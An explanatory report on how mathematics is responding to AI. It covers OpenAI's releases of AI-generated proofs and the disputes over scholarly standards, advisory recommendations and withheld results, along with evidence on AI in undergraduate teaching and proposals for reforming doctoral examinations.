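He noticed that if you start with nth powers and keep subtracting like this, you eventually reach a row in which every number is n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. For cubes this is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6. He made no progress on Fermat, but when he later studied difference sequences at school, he understood them much better than he otherwise would have.

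Gowers disagreed with the medalists about whether solving problems or understanding comes first. He thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum, from those who mainly want to solve problems and see understanding as a means to that, to those with the opposite priority. He did not want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they had the wrong temperament.

This is a good objection to the wording of the declaration, and it also applies to Melanie Matchett Wood's view that the purpose of mathematics is understanding. But it does little to defend the companies. Mathematicians who love solving problems have, if anything, more to lose when a machine solves them first. Gowers agreed that mathematics was in a crisis but analyzed the crisis differently.

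He also disclosed that OpenAI had given him early access to some models and free use of its Pro models, but had never paid him. His research group had spent years trying to make computers prove theorems by studying how people prove them, and the success of language models had removed one of the group's main reasons for existing.

### The Association for Human Mathematics

Another group, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM), urged mathematicians to "discontinue their work with OpenAI". Its communications working group made the call on October 7, the day after the October release, in a statement that described the release as a demonstration of power, not scholarship (AHM, 2026). The association started in the same week as the medalists' declaration, although Howlett reports that its founders had begun planning before the Navier–Stokes announcement.

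The association mainly argued that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI, which claimed legitimacy from the Advisory Group, had gone ahead despite the group's request that companies not test advanced problems on internal models. The association also rejected OpenAI's claim that the release advanced mathematics.

The association was right about the Advisory Group's request, which OpenAI did not follow. Its second argument is much weaker, since number theorists were building on the release's theorem about the Riemann zeta function within weeks. Scott Aaronson expected the October results to lead to practical uses, and he also wants human understanding to stay at the center of mathematics. Someone can therefore share the association's main value and still think the release was worth having.

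OpenAI replied to this kind of criticism on the day of the release. It said it wanted to give scientists its most capable tools and was working to release the model responsibly, so it needed to keep evaluating its internal models on mathematics. A company does need to test a model before selling it, but it could do so on unpublished problems like First Proof's, without announcing answers to famous open ones. As Smirnov said, that has become harder because the best systems now solve most of First Proof's problems. This difficulty helps explain why OpenAI tried the open problems, but it is a weaker explanation for why the company announced more than 100 answers before showing anyone the proofs.

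### How the Advisory Group began

Wood chose to advise the companies. She is the only Harvard member of the Advisory Group, often called AGMAI. The Harvard Crimson reports that OpenAI approached several mathematicians about an advisory board of its own, and that they declined and organized independently. The Advisory Group says OpenAI agreed to this. The Institute for Advanced Study, a research center in Princeton, hosts the group and gives it technical, legal and communications support.

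The other eight members are François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Martin Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil and the physicist Edward Witten. They don't all agree; for example, Hairer signed the medalists' declaration and Gowers declined to. The group introduced itself on Tao's blog in *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The members take no pay, offer advice to any AI company and publish their recommendations. Hairer (2026), in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI*, added that they had signed nothing limiting what they could say in public, apart from confidentiality requirements. The group has no power over any company's decisions.

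Jerome Buzzi commented under Hairer's post that AI companies could easily have hired academics to help them meet academic standards if they had been at all interested. He thought mathematicians would do better to spend their energy organizing themselves.

Hairer had already conceded that companies might ignore the group or use its advice for publicity. But he thought mathematicians could hardly complain about poor scholarship if they refused to answer when a company asked how to do better. A refusal would also let OpenAI portray them as out-of-touch Luddites. The medalists' declaration, which nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed by then, had called on AI companies to help address the problems. Hairer felt it would be hypocritical to sign it and then turn down the first chance to talk to one of those companies.

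### What the Advisory Group recommended

The group's first task was to advise OpenAI on releasing the results it had announced on September 21. More than 600 people answered the group's request for comments. Eight days after the announcement, the group published *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) and said that a clear plurality of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and people who answer such a survey tend to have strong opinions, so the recommendations may not represent what most mathematicians think.

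The group first asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside mathematicians cannot use. The rest of its advice is for companies that carry on anyway. The group recommends that a mathematician who fully understands a result and takes responsibility for it share it in the usual way, through a preprint, a journal submission and talks. Its more detailed recommendations cover results that nobody yet understands. OpenAI published the October release a week later and said it had drawn on the group's advice.

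| What the Advisory Group asked of AI companies | What OpenAI did in the October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Used an internal model and defended the practice |
| Search the literature and cite the source of related ideas | Set up a procedure for citations and promised better ones in future |
| Write each proof as a readable paper with a friendly introduction | Published manuscripts and promised better exposition in future |
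| Use a scholarly repository that no AI company controls, with permanent identifiers and a record of changes | Used its own GitHub repository, which records changes, and kept looking for a community-hosted one |
| Name the model, and publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for each result | Called it an internal frontier model; published prompts and summaries for 10 results |
| State the time taken and the estimated cost for each result | Estimated computing in terms of ChatGPT Pro use, about three hours on average |
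| Formalize proofs as far as possible and state clearly what remains unchecked | Formalized top-line results for about 42% of manuscripts and promised more |
| Explain how it chose the problems and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve | Reported about 4,000 attempts but did not list them all |
| Fund work on human understanding, and let independent nonprofits allocate the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

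OpenAI did worst on the prompts and summaries, which it published for only ten of 372 results (2.7%). It could easily have published the other prompts, since nearly all the results came from a single agent and a single prompt. The summaries would have taken more work, though a language model could have drafted them. Without this material, outsiders cannot tell whether someone at OpenAI suggested the main idea of a proof or only pasted in the problem.

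Its reporting of failures was better but still incomplete. The Advisory Group had asked about problems of comparable difficulty, and a single total could mix famous conjectures with minor questions. A list of the problems the model had failed to solve would also have helped mathematicians decide what to work on. That information does little to advertise a model, so Schlank's worry about the profit motive seems justified here.

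The group advised companies to cite the paper that first introduced an idea, even if their model discovered the idea independently. The author deserves the citation either way, so nobody has to settle whether the model copied the idea. The group admitted that current models might not meet the standard of attribution expected of mathematicians, but it insisted that companies must still do their best.

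This would give Riva the credit he wants but no control over training. None of the group's rules for the initial release of results concerns training data, so a company could follow them all and still train on his papers without asking.

Where a paper is published matters for similar reasons. The owner of a GitHub repository can delete it or rewrite its history, so OpenAI could remove or alter a manuscript there after other mathematicians have cited it. Scholarly repositories give each version of a paper an identifier that its authors cannot simply remove. OpenAI acknowledged the problem, saying it was still exploring alternatives that met the group's guidelines.

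The group also asked companies not to treat mathematical results as marketing, because this burdens mathematicians. In a short summary posted the next day, Capucci (2026) approved of this and of the opening request to stop. He also singled out the group's view that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. Equal access would make it less unfair to compete with a company that has a better model than anyone else. It wouldn't satisfy the Association for Human Mathematics, which wants people to work with OpenAI less.

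The group's advice may have changed the release. OpenAI credited the group, and several features of the release match what the group had asked for. But OpenAI had already published many details about the time and computing behind its Navier–Stokes proof before the group existed, so it might have done some of this anyway. A week was also too short to improve the citations in 722 manuscripts or to formalize them all. OpenAI turned down one request, the only one that would have changed what it researches and not just how it publishes.

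### How the late October release differed

OpenAI released its work differently on October 26, when it announced three more results. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) describes the company's manuscripts as "raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding. Before the announcement, OpenAI had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" who would organize groups to study the results. The experts recommended a different release strategy for each result.

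Experts advised OpenAI to publish its proof of the local smoothing conjecture at once, as it had published the October release. *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026, in Chinese) reports that the company obtained the proof on October 18, formalized it in Lean the next day, and then spent about a week consulting people before releasing both versions.

The second result disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which hundreds of papers had assumed. The hypothesis holds, roughly, that any method for deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables can be made true must, in the worst case, take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. OpenAI asked Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California, San Diego, and Ryan Williams of MIT to lead the work of checking and explaining the proof. Impagliazzo and Paturi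 had proposed the hypothesis with Francis Zane.

The third was about Yang–Mills theory, the kind of quantum theory that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to construct the theory rigorously and prove that its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero. OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists. It gave the material to a committee of five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross. Two of the five, Arthur Jaffe and Michael Douglas, have Harvard connections.

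The Advisory Group objected to this kind of arrangement almost immediately. On October 27, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its request for immediate release on Mastodon. The group expressed great respect for the scientists OpenAI had asked to lead the work, but insisted that understanding should develop in the open, "with everyone given the same access". OpenAI had said it was waiting for the Lean formalization. By OpenAI's own account this was now complete, so the group saw no scientific reason for further delay.

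In its September recommendations, the group had already asked companies to pay for efforts to understand AI-written proofs but not to direct them. When OpenAI chooses the shepherds, it also chooses who sees a proof first, and those people have a head start on any follow-up paper.

Gross's committee withheld the Yang–Mills material anyway. On November 3, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that they were checking whether the definitions and statements in the Lean proof matched the standard ones. They promised to announce any release a full day in advance.

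Douglas and colleagues reported on November 25 that the formal theorem OpenAI offered was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction relies on, nearly two months after the Advisory Group had asked AI companies to search the literature so that they could credit such work.

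Based on this experience, the committee argued for holding such material back for a short, fixed period, so that readers receive it with an account of what it establishes. It pointed out that arXiv's moderators also hold papers for a few days. This argument is reasonable for a delay of days or weeks but less convincing for secrecy, because other specialists could have looked for the same weakness if they had been able to read the proof, much as readers found errors in the October release.

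In the end, the committee decided that a group should not set the rules it applies, and that physicists should first discuss the policy publicly. Until then, it would not delay any release. It published all the remaining OpenAI material that day, marked each item as unassessed, and listed the problems it already knew about.

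## What should undergraduates do with and without AI?

Instructors of several introductory mathematics courses at Harvard barred technology from their classes and sections in fall 2026. Brendan Kelly, who directs the introductory program, told Tang and Zhao that he hopes to balance the use of AI tools with meaningful learning. He said the policies prioritize an education that "elevates students' skills, dispositions, and academic identities."

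### What the policies cover

Tang and Zhao do not name the courses or list the barred devices. They also do not report what students may use for homework or how much it counts toward the grade. The policies seem to apply only during class, so students can presumably still use chatbots outside it. Harvard Mathematics Department's *Mathematics 1A (fall)* (2026), the catalog page for the first full calculus course, lists no technology rule.

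The introductory courses range from Math Ma, which combines precalculus with calculus, to Math 55, for students who already have extensive experience with proofs. According to Harvard Mathematics Department's *Math for First Year Students* (2026), five of them meet in small sections three times a week. A Math 1a section lasts 75 minutes, so a technology-free policy there would cover 3.75 hours a week. Harvard undergraduates reported an average of 7 hours of weekly work outside class for each course in fall 2025, according to The Harvard Crimson's *More Work, Fewer Screens* (2026). For a student with that workload, class time makes up

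3.75 ÷ (3.75 + 7) ≈ 35%

of the time spent on the course. The real share is probably lower, because mathematics has one of the two heaviest workloads at the College. Students therefore do most of their mathematics where a classroom policy does not apply.

In-person exams partly make up for this. Laura DeMarco, the director of undergraduate studies, told The Harvard Crimson in February 2025 that all introductory mathematics courses require them. A student who lets AI do the homework will have to work without it in these exams, though the first midterm may be weeks away.

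The *Generative AI guidance* (2026) for Stanford's Math 51 lets students consult notes, textbooks, staff and classmates on homework, preferably after trying a problem alone. They may also use AI to devise new examples and test their understanding of an idea. Once they finish consulting, they must write the solution in their own words.

This rule treats a chatbot rather like a classmate. But two students stuck on the same problem have to find a way forward together, and the one who explains a step often understands it better afterward. A chatbot can usually give them the whole solution before either has had an idea. DeMarco told Tang and Zhao that her department was still deciding where such tools belong in a subject that people pursue together.

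Other Harvard departments face similar questions. The Crimson reviewed about 4,300 syllabi and found that the share with a device ban rose from 6% in 2023–24 to about 14% in 2025–26. The share with an AI policy rose from roughly 40% to 57%, and most of the new policies limited AI use. David Deming, the dean of Harvard College, favors what he calls a barbell approach, allowing AI in some areas and prohibiting it in others, as Urundul and Binyamin (2026) report in *This Year I Believe We Must Act*. He expects the College's guidelines to be advisory, with options that range from enforcing a ban to building AI into a course, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Deming Says Harvard Must “Move Faster” on AI* (2026).

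Rules for senior theses are looser in the sciences than elsewhere. *Harvard Departments Split on AI Use in Senior Theses* (Connolly and Rose, 2026) reports that six of Harvard's 50 concentrations, or majors, ban AI at every stage of the thesis, none of them in the Science Division. Amanda Claybaugh, the dean of undergraduate education, thinks thesis rules should follow what researchers in each discipline do. A mathematics student might therefore learn calculus in a technology-free classroom and use AI for research three years later.

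Michael Brenner redesigned one of his courses around AI instead of banning it, the Harvard Gazette (2025) reports. Harvard had been teaching the course since before he was born.

### Why teach without technology?

Students learn mathematics largely by working on problems they cannot yet solve. If they ask a chatbot too early, they skip that work, and they may not notice, because a good solution seems obvious once they have read it. In a room without devices, they have to try the problems themselves, and the instructor can see where they get stuck.

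The argument applies more to beginners than to researchers. An, Baumer and colleagues argue in *Generative AI hasn't changed learning* that AI helps experts but does not similarly help novices become experts. Novices need a foundation of knowledge, and they don't build it when they use AI to get answers. In Mineo's *Is AI dulling our minds?* (2025), Dan Levy of the Harvard Kennedy School expects students to learn little when AI does the work for them, but thinks it can help when it does the work with them. His view supports a ban only if students can't be relied on to work with AI instead of having it do the work for them.

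A technology-free policy also removes ordinary distractions, and there is good evidence that this helps. In *The Impact of Computer Usage on Academic Performance* (2017), Carter, Greenberg and Walker allowed laptops and tablets in some randomly chosen economics classes at the US Military Academy and prohibited them in others. Students in the classes that allowed them scored 0.18 standard deviations lower on the final exam, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 43rd percentile. Harvard's policies could therefore be worthwhile even if chatbots did no harm.

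The policies would look mistaken if students in ordinary sections did equally well on the same in-person exams, or if a class that used AI did better. They would also achieve much less if students had a chatbot do all their homework after class. A strict ban would also make class harder for students who take notes on a tablet or need a device because of a disability.

Another objection, raised in an opinion article in the Harvard Independent, a student newspaper, is that students from AI-free classrooms will join workplaces where using AI is already routine. The article cited the investment firm Carlyle Group, where 90% of 2,300 employees were using ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot. This is a good reason to teach students to use AI at some point, but a weaker reason to put it in a calculus class, since a graduate who knows calculus can better judge what a chatbot produces.

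### Practicing with a chatbot, then working alone

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment on this question, which randomly assigned nearly 1,000 mathematics students in Turkish high schools to three groups in 2023–24. After a teacher had reviewed some material, all the students worked on practice problems with their notes and textbook. One group could also use GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A second group had GPT Tutor, which had instructions, written with help from teachers, to give hints and withhold answers. Both tools ran on GPT-4. The third group had no AI. Everyone then took an exam without notes or AI.

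During practice, students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who had practiced without AI. These percentages are relative, so if students without AI averaged 60 points, the GPT Base group would average about 50. GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam.

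Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch". The practice scores suggested the opposite, so homework could mislead instructors who use it to judge a course. The experiment fits Harvard's policies quite closely, because the students were in a classroom and GPT Base resembles what a student can open on a laptop in class. But the students were younger than Harvard undergraduates, and they took the exam soon after the practice, so the experiment did not measure what they would remember at the end of a term.

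### When an AI tutor beat a Harvard class

A Harvard experiment with the same underlying model had nearly the opposite result. *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) studied 194 undergraduates in an introductory physics course over two weeks in fall 2023. In the first week, half the students learned about surface tension at home with an AI tutor, and the other half learned about it in class. The groups swapped for the second week's lesson, on fluid flow. Because each student tried both methods, differences between the groups mattered less.

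The researchers compared the AI tutor with a class that was already good. Kestin teaches by "active learning", in which students work on problems together and receive feedback before he explains the material. The researchers gave the tutor the activities and feedback notes that he planned to use in class. According to KQED, they also instructed it to encourage students to think and try before it revealed an answer.

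The median test score before the lessons was 2.75. Afterward it was 4.5 for students who had used the tutor and 3.5 for those who had gone to class. The gains were therefore

4.5 − 2.75 = 1.75 and 3.5 − 2.75 = 0.75,

so the tutored students gained more than twice as much. The published version, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025), puts the advantage at between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations. Students also spent less time with the tutor than in class, and felt more engaged.

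These are very large effects for education research, but they come from two lessons and tests taken immediately afterward. The experiment also had no group that studied the same material alone at home without AI, so part of the gain may have come from students working at their own pace.

The researchers suggested that students could first meet difficult material with an AI tutor at home, which would leave class time for advanced problem-solving and group work (Harvard Gazette, 2024). The classroom itself could still be technology-free under this plan.

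### What newer university trials found

In two recent trials, researchers randomly chose which university classes would get AI, and the results point in different directions. Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, followed 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters, from spring 2025 to spring 2026. The instructors designed their own AI tools with technical help from the research team. Some made tutors that gave extra practice, and others made coaches that responded by asking students questions. The researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tool immediately or one term later, then compared how exam scores had changed from earlier years in the two groups.

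Students' scores on exams without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations when the researchers analyzed individual students, and by 0.26 when they analyzed whole classes. A gain of 0.32 would move a median student to about the 63rd percentile, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59, so the true benefit could be small. The researchers detected no change in engagement or course ratings.

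The subjects included probability, statistics and optimization, mostly with practical applications, so the trial does not show that AI would help in a course on proofs. It also did not compare AI with a ban, because students in the comparison classes could presumably still use an ordinary chatbot at home.

In the other trial, at the University of Maryland, an AI assistant reduced students' engagement and hurt their grades, as Barshay (2026) describes in *Same researcher, opposite results*. The university had developed the assistant and planned to offer it to all 40,000 of its students, but the provost asked Jing Liu to test it first. In fall 2025, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it to their courses, which included mathematics, English and biology. The other 15 taught the same courses without it.

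A smaller experiment in economics came closer to testing a ban on AI. In *Does AI Change How Students Learn?*, an instructor describes teaching two sections of the same course back to back, with identical assignments and exams. Students in the afternoon section were trained to use AI and could use it if they disclosed it, while those in the morning section could not use it. The students with AI felt more efficient and confident but did no better on supervised exams. With only two sections, a difference between the morning and afternoon students could easily have hidden a modest effect. If the result is right, though, banning AI has little effect on how much students learn.

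### Replacing graded homework with tutorials

Stanford instructors have instead tried assigning homework without grading it. In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) tested small tutorials, like those at Oxford and Cambridge, in an introductory probability course in spring 2026. They matched students by pretest score and randomly assigned them to tutorials or ordinary graded homework. Both groups received the same problems. Students in the graded-homework group could attend weekly sections, and the staff advised them not to use AI.

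In the tutorials, four students met a teaching assistant or the professor for 50 minutes each week. Each student worked on a variant of a homework problem at the board, without notes and without knowing in advance which problem they would get. The grade was 0, 1 or 2, for preparation and effort, so a student who had worked hard but got stuck could still earn full marks.

For example, let X be a random number that equals 2ᵏ with probability 2⁻ᵏ, for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The homework asked for the average value of log₂X, and the tutorial asked for the average of √X:

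E[log₂X] = 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + … = 2

E[√X] = 1/√2 + 1/2 + 1/(2√2) + … = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41

A common mistake is to average X first and then take the logarithm or square root. Each term in the average of X equals 1, so that average is infinite, and the mistake gives an infinite answer to both questions. In the tutorial, a student who understood the first calculation could do the second in a few minutes, but one who had taken the answer 2 from a chatbot would have no answer to copy.

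Among the 66 students who agreed to share their data, those in tutorials scored 14.9 percentage points higher on the midterm than the control group, after adjustment for the pretest. On the final, which 64 of the students took, the tutorial group scored 11.4 points higher. Some of the gain may have come from extra teaching, because tutorials were required and the control group's sections were not. Duchi and colleagues suspect that AI also made ordinary homework less useful, but they could not separate the two effects.

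With tutorials, students who outsource their homework face consequences within days, instead of weeks later as under Harvard's combination of technology-free classes and in-person exams. Tutorials also need a lot of staff. Duchi and colleagues calculate that a university needs fewer than four students for every hour of teaching-assistant time. Their own university has 1.5 to 2 students per hour, while some large public universities have 3 or 4. The doctoral summit also recommended more oral assessment, so Harvard's mathematicians may not need much persuading to adopt tutorials.

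### Why the results differ

Both the Turkish and Harvard experiments used GPT-4 in the same academic year, so the model can't explain their contrasting results. They differed in how students used it: GPT Base gave students answers while they were supposed to be practicing, while Kestin's tutor gave them a carefully planned lesson and made them attempt the problems. Bastani and colleagues saw much the same contrast within their own experiment, where GPT Tutor withheld answers and largely avoided the harm.

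The comparison groups also differed. The Turkish students without AI practiced on their own, which is a demanding way to learn. Kestin's students without AI took a class that moved at the same pace for everyone. An AI tutor can be better than a class for learning new material but worse than solving problems alone for consolidating it.

Li and colleagues attribute their good results to the instructors, who knew their students and could change a tool that did not work. That may be why Maryland's centrally designed assistant did worse, but the two trials differed in many other ways, including how they measured learning. Instructors also could not always control their tools. One reported changing the chatbot's instructions several times without stopping it from answering the discussion questions. Hamsa Bastani and Alp Sungu worked on both this trial and the Turkish experiment, so the conflicting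 results do not come from rival groups of researchers.

Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 and could well be better tutors. In *StudentBench* (2026), students learned about as much from AI tutors as from human tutors who taught them one-on-one by video, as measured by tests modeled on the GRE, a graduate school admissions exam. But a stronger model does not make a student think harder. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a review that combines many earlier experiments, found no significant difference between model versions, including between ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4. Better models might even tempt students to rely on them more, since students have less reason to check an answer that is nearly always right.

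Overall, the evidence supports keeping general-purpose chatbots away from beginners while they practice, but not keeping every AI tool out of a course. Harvard's policies are reasonable but limited, and the experiments suggest that what students do with AI outside class matters at least as much as those policies.

### Is mathematics still worth studying?

All of this assumes that students should learn mathematics at all. Evan Tsingos, a Harvard undergraduate who studies physics and mathematics, argues that they should in *Math Is Still Worth Studying in the Age of AI*, published in the Crimson on November 5 (Tsingos, 2026). He describes feeling both excited and deeply uncertain after OpenAI's results. He gives two reasons to keep studying mathematics, which he intends to hold even if AI becomes far better than the best human mathematicians. He does not rely on the beauty of mathematics, because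 people disagree about what is beautiful.

His first reason is that people need mathematics to understand the world. Once a scientist has stated the basic assumptions of a theory, mathematics determines what follows from them. This is a strong reason for a physics student, who cannot understand quantum mechanics by leaving the mathematics to a machine. It is weaker for someone who only needs a safe bridge or an accurate forecast, and who can use the results without following the derivation. It also applies unevenly within mathematics, since calculus and linear algebra are essential to physics, but much of what OpenAI's models proved in October has no known use in describing the world.

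Tsingos's second reason is that proofs teach people to think. A student must justify each step, examine the definitions and consider unusual cases. Tsingos believes these habits are valuable in every part of life. People have made similar claims about mathematics for centuries, but it is hard to show that a skill learned in one subject carries over to others.

There is some evidence that it does. In *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* (2013), Attridge and Inglis followed students in England for a year as they studied either advanced mathematics or English literature. The mathematics students became better at rejecting invalid arguments from "if … then" statements, but did not improve at every kind of valid argument. The students had chosen their own subjects, so the course may not have caused the whole difference. The test also measured formal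 reasoning, so the result may not extend to the rest of life.

Tsingos points out that people defend the humanities the same way. That weakens his second reason for studying mathematics in particular, since a student could learn careful thinking from philosophy instead. But mistakes are usually easier to demonstrate in a proof than in an essay.

The articles by Tsingos and by Tang and Zhao give no enrollment figures, so they do not show whether Harvard students are turning away from mathematics. In The Crimson's workload analysis, the time students reported spending on mathematics courses changed by less than 4% over the three years before the new policies. This gives no sign that students were using AI to work less, although they might have spent the same hours differently.

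The second reason also depends on how students use AI. Tsingos likes proofs because "there is nowhere to hide", but a student who hands in a chatbot's proof can hide that they don't understand it. A student who writes a proof and then asks the chatbot only to point out the first wrong step still has to work out how to fix it.

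## How should doctoral students be trained and examined?

A student has to prove something new to earn a PhD in mathematics, and AI systems can now often prove new results too. In September 2026, 24 mathematicians met at Harvard for the doctoral summit to work out how graduate programs should change. Tang and Zhao report that the group recommended more in-person written and oral assessment, and wanted students to learn to use AI tools in their research.

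### How a mathematics PhD has worked

Doctoral students usually begin with courses in the main branches of mathematics, then take qualifying examinations, which test whether they know enough to start research. According to Wesleyan University's *Doctor of Philosophy in Mathematics*, students there take examinations in three subjects, such as algebra, analysis and topology, in the summer after their first year. By the end of their third year, they must also pass an oral examination to become official candidates for the degree.

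Around this time an adviser usually suggests a first research problem. The problem should be new but within a beginner's reach, so it is often to prove a special case of a larger conjecture or a known theorem under weaker assumptions. The student may spend two or three years on it and will be stuck for much of that time, which is how people learn to tell a promising approach from a hopeless one. The resulting theorems go into a thesis, which the student defends before a committee of professors.

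In *Training Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (2026), Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia explains that departments could rely so heavily on the thesis because strong, original results were good evidence that a student had technical skill, persistence, knowledge of a field and some judgment. Departments did not need to test each of these separately.

### What AI does to the thesis problem

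Terence Tao argued in May 2026 that the problems professors use to train students now largely overlap with those AI can plausibly solve. A problem that a beginner can solve by adapting known methods probably also suits a model trained on most of the literature. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) write in *Mathematics of the Future* that language models can now produce a decent result within an hour, with little or no human help.

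A thesis is therefore weaker evidence about the person who wrote it. Koberda points out that this also affects students who never use AI, because readers can't tell from a finished proof who did the thinking.

Students can also lose their problems altogether. Tsingos recounts that the Fields Medalist Hugo Duminil-Copin saw every problem he was working on solved in the October release. An established professor can start again, but a student usually has one main problem and only a few years of funding. OpenAI's model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted for that release. If a thesis problem faced the same risk five times during a doctorate, the chance of losing it would be

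1 − 0.94⁵ ≈ 27%.

The real risk could be higher, because models keep improving and most thesis problems are easier than the ones OpenAI chose. It could also be lower, because perhaps nobody will think to give an obscure question to an AI system.

An adviser could give a student a group of related questions, so that no single theorem is likely to settle them all. This is safer than trying a problem on a good model before suggesting it, as First Proof's organizers do when they choose test problems. If the model solves the problem, the adviser has to find another, and if it fails, a better model may succeed a year later. The adviser would also be giving an unpublished idea to an AI company.

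### Who took part in the doctoral summit

Dan Freed, Joe Harris, Mark Kisin and Melanie Matchett Wood, all of Harvard, organized the meeting on September 17 and 18. The participants CMSA listed came from 13 universities. A panel of graduate students and postdocs also spoke to them. Three participants, Mohammed Abouzaid, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams, help run First Proof, so they knew in detail what AI-written proofs looked like.

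Another participant, Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, had published an essay, *A beginning for mathematics*, three days earlier. Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon surpass people at most or all aspects of mathematics, and he worries that universities could then let human understanding stall. He thinks this is plausibly the default if they don't adapt, but he expects them to avoid it.

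The group offered its recommendations as a starting point for discussion in each department, and they are not binding. All 13 universities have large research departments, and a small department with few professors in each field would find it harder to examine more students in person. The group also met 18 days before the October release, and that release made the problem of vanishing thesis topics much more obvious.

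The organizers' reading list includes *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* (Glickenstein, 2026), a detailed plan for putting such recommendations into practice. David Glickenstein, who teaches at the University of Arizona and did not take part in the summit, argues that programs should explicitly test mathematical judgment, by which he means the ability to decide whether a definition, claim or proof is sound. He discloses that he used a language model to help draft the paper and takes responsibility for the result, as he wants students to do.

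### Written examinations in person

The simplest problem is that a correct homework solution no longer shows what a student knows, and in-person written examinations address it. Glickenstein would keep timed qualifying examinations free of AI and devote perhaps 20% to 30% of each to questions that test judgment. Students might have to find the first error in a proof, repair a theorem that lacks a condition, or compare two similar definitions.

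In one of his sample questions, a student claims that if a sequence of functions converges at every point, and their integrals converge too, then the functions converge uniformly. Uniform convergence means that the largest gap between the functions and their limit shrinks to zero. The examinee must evaluate the claim, give a counterexample if it is false, and then state a similar theorem that is true.

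The functions xⁿ, for x between 0 and 1, are a counterexample. As n grows, xⁿ approaches 0 for every x below 1, but it stays equal to 1 at x = 1. The integrals also behave well:

∫₀¹ xⁿ dx = 1/(n + 1) → 0,

which is the integral of the limit. But for any n, however large, xⁿ is still close to 1 when x is just below 1, so the largest gap never shrinks.

Dini's theorem is a true statement of the same kind. If each function in a sequence is continuous on a closed interval and no larger than the one before, and the sequence converges pointwise to a continuous limit, then the convergence is uniform. The functions xⁿ satisfy every condition except the last, since their limit jumps from 0 to 1. A student who has only memorized the proof may not see why that condition matters.

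These questions would take faculty little time. Professors already set and grade qualifying examinations, although they would have to write new flawed proofs regularly because students share old examinations.

The main objection is that a timed examination measures speed and preparation, while research requires patience. Glickenstein concedes that students can do well by rehearsing standard proofs. He also cites McLaughlin and colleagues (2024), who found limited evidence about which kinds of qualifying examinations are effective. Students usually take these examinations before they begin a thesis, so someone could pass and then leave most of the research to AI.

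### Oral examinations and the thesis defense

Oral examinations can test how well students understand their own research. Glickenstein suggests asking where a proof uses each assumption, which lemma is central to the argument and what the student would try if the approach failed. An examiner could also show the student a plausible but false proof and ask what is wrong with it.

Koberda wants the thesis defense to count for more than it usually does. Examiners might change an assumption and ask which steps no longer hold, or have the student reconstruct part of the argument at the board. A student who used AI to find a proof could still pass by mastering it, but any student who did not understand their proof would struggle.

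This makes an oral examination harder to evade than a rule against AI. Glickenstein draws on Corbin and colleagues (2025), who distinguish rules that depend on students' compliance from changes to the assessment itself. Departments can't reliably enforce a ban on AI over several years of research, and Glickenstein advises them not to rely on software meant to detect AI-written text.

Longer defenses would be affordable for most departments. If 12 students finish each year and three professors spend an extra two hours on each of them, the cost is

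12 × 3 × 2 = 72 hours

of faculty time a year, plus preparation. Oral examinations in courses would cost more. Two 20-minute examinations for each of 15 students take 10 hours, while an instructor who lectures three hours a week for 13 weeks spends 39 hours in the classroom. Each course would therefore need about a quarter more contact time, and a department with 20 such courses a year would need 200 extra hours.

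Fairness is a more serious problem than cost. Koberda warns that nerves, personality, language or disability can affect how well a student does in an oral examination, and that examiners may reward charisma and speed. He would treat the defense as one piece of evidence among several and offer other supervised or longer formats where appropriate.

He also sees a danger in testing judgment, because it is harder to measure than a list of theorems. Senior mathematicians could use a vague standard such as "taste" to favor their own students. Departments could reduce this risk by publishing their criteria and including examiners from outside the adviser's circle.

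A defense comes at the end of a doctorate, so a committee that discovers a serious gap in a student's understanding must either overlook it or fail someone after five or more years of work. With shorter oral examinations every year, committees would find such gaps while the student still had time to fill them.

### Training students to use AI

The summit also wanted students to learn to use AI tools in research. Harvard's doctoral students reportedly get Anthropic's Fable model free, so the main difficulty there is checking the output rather than getting access. Koberda observes that almost anyone can get a model to produce a sophisticated proof, but finding a subtle mistake in it can take years of training.

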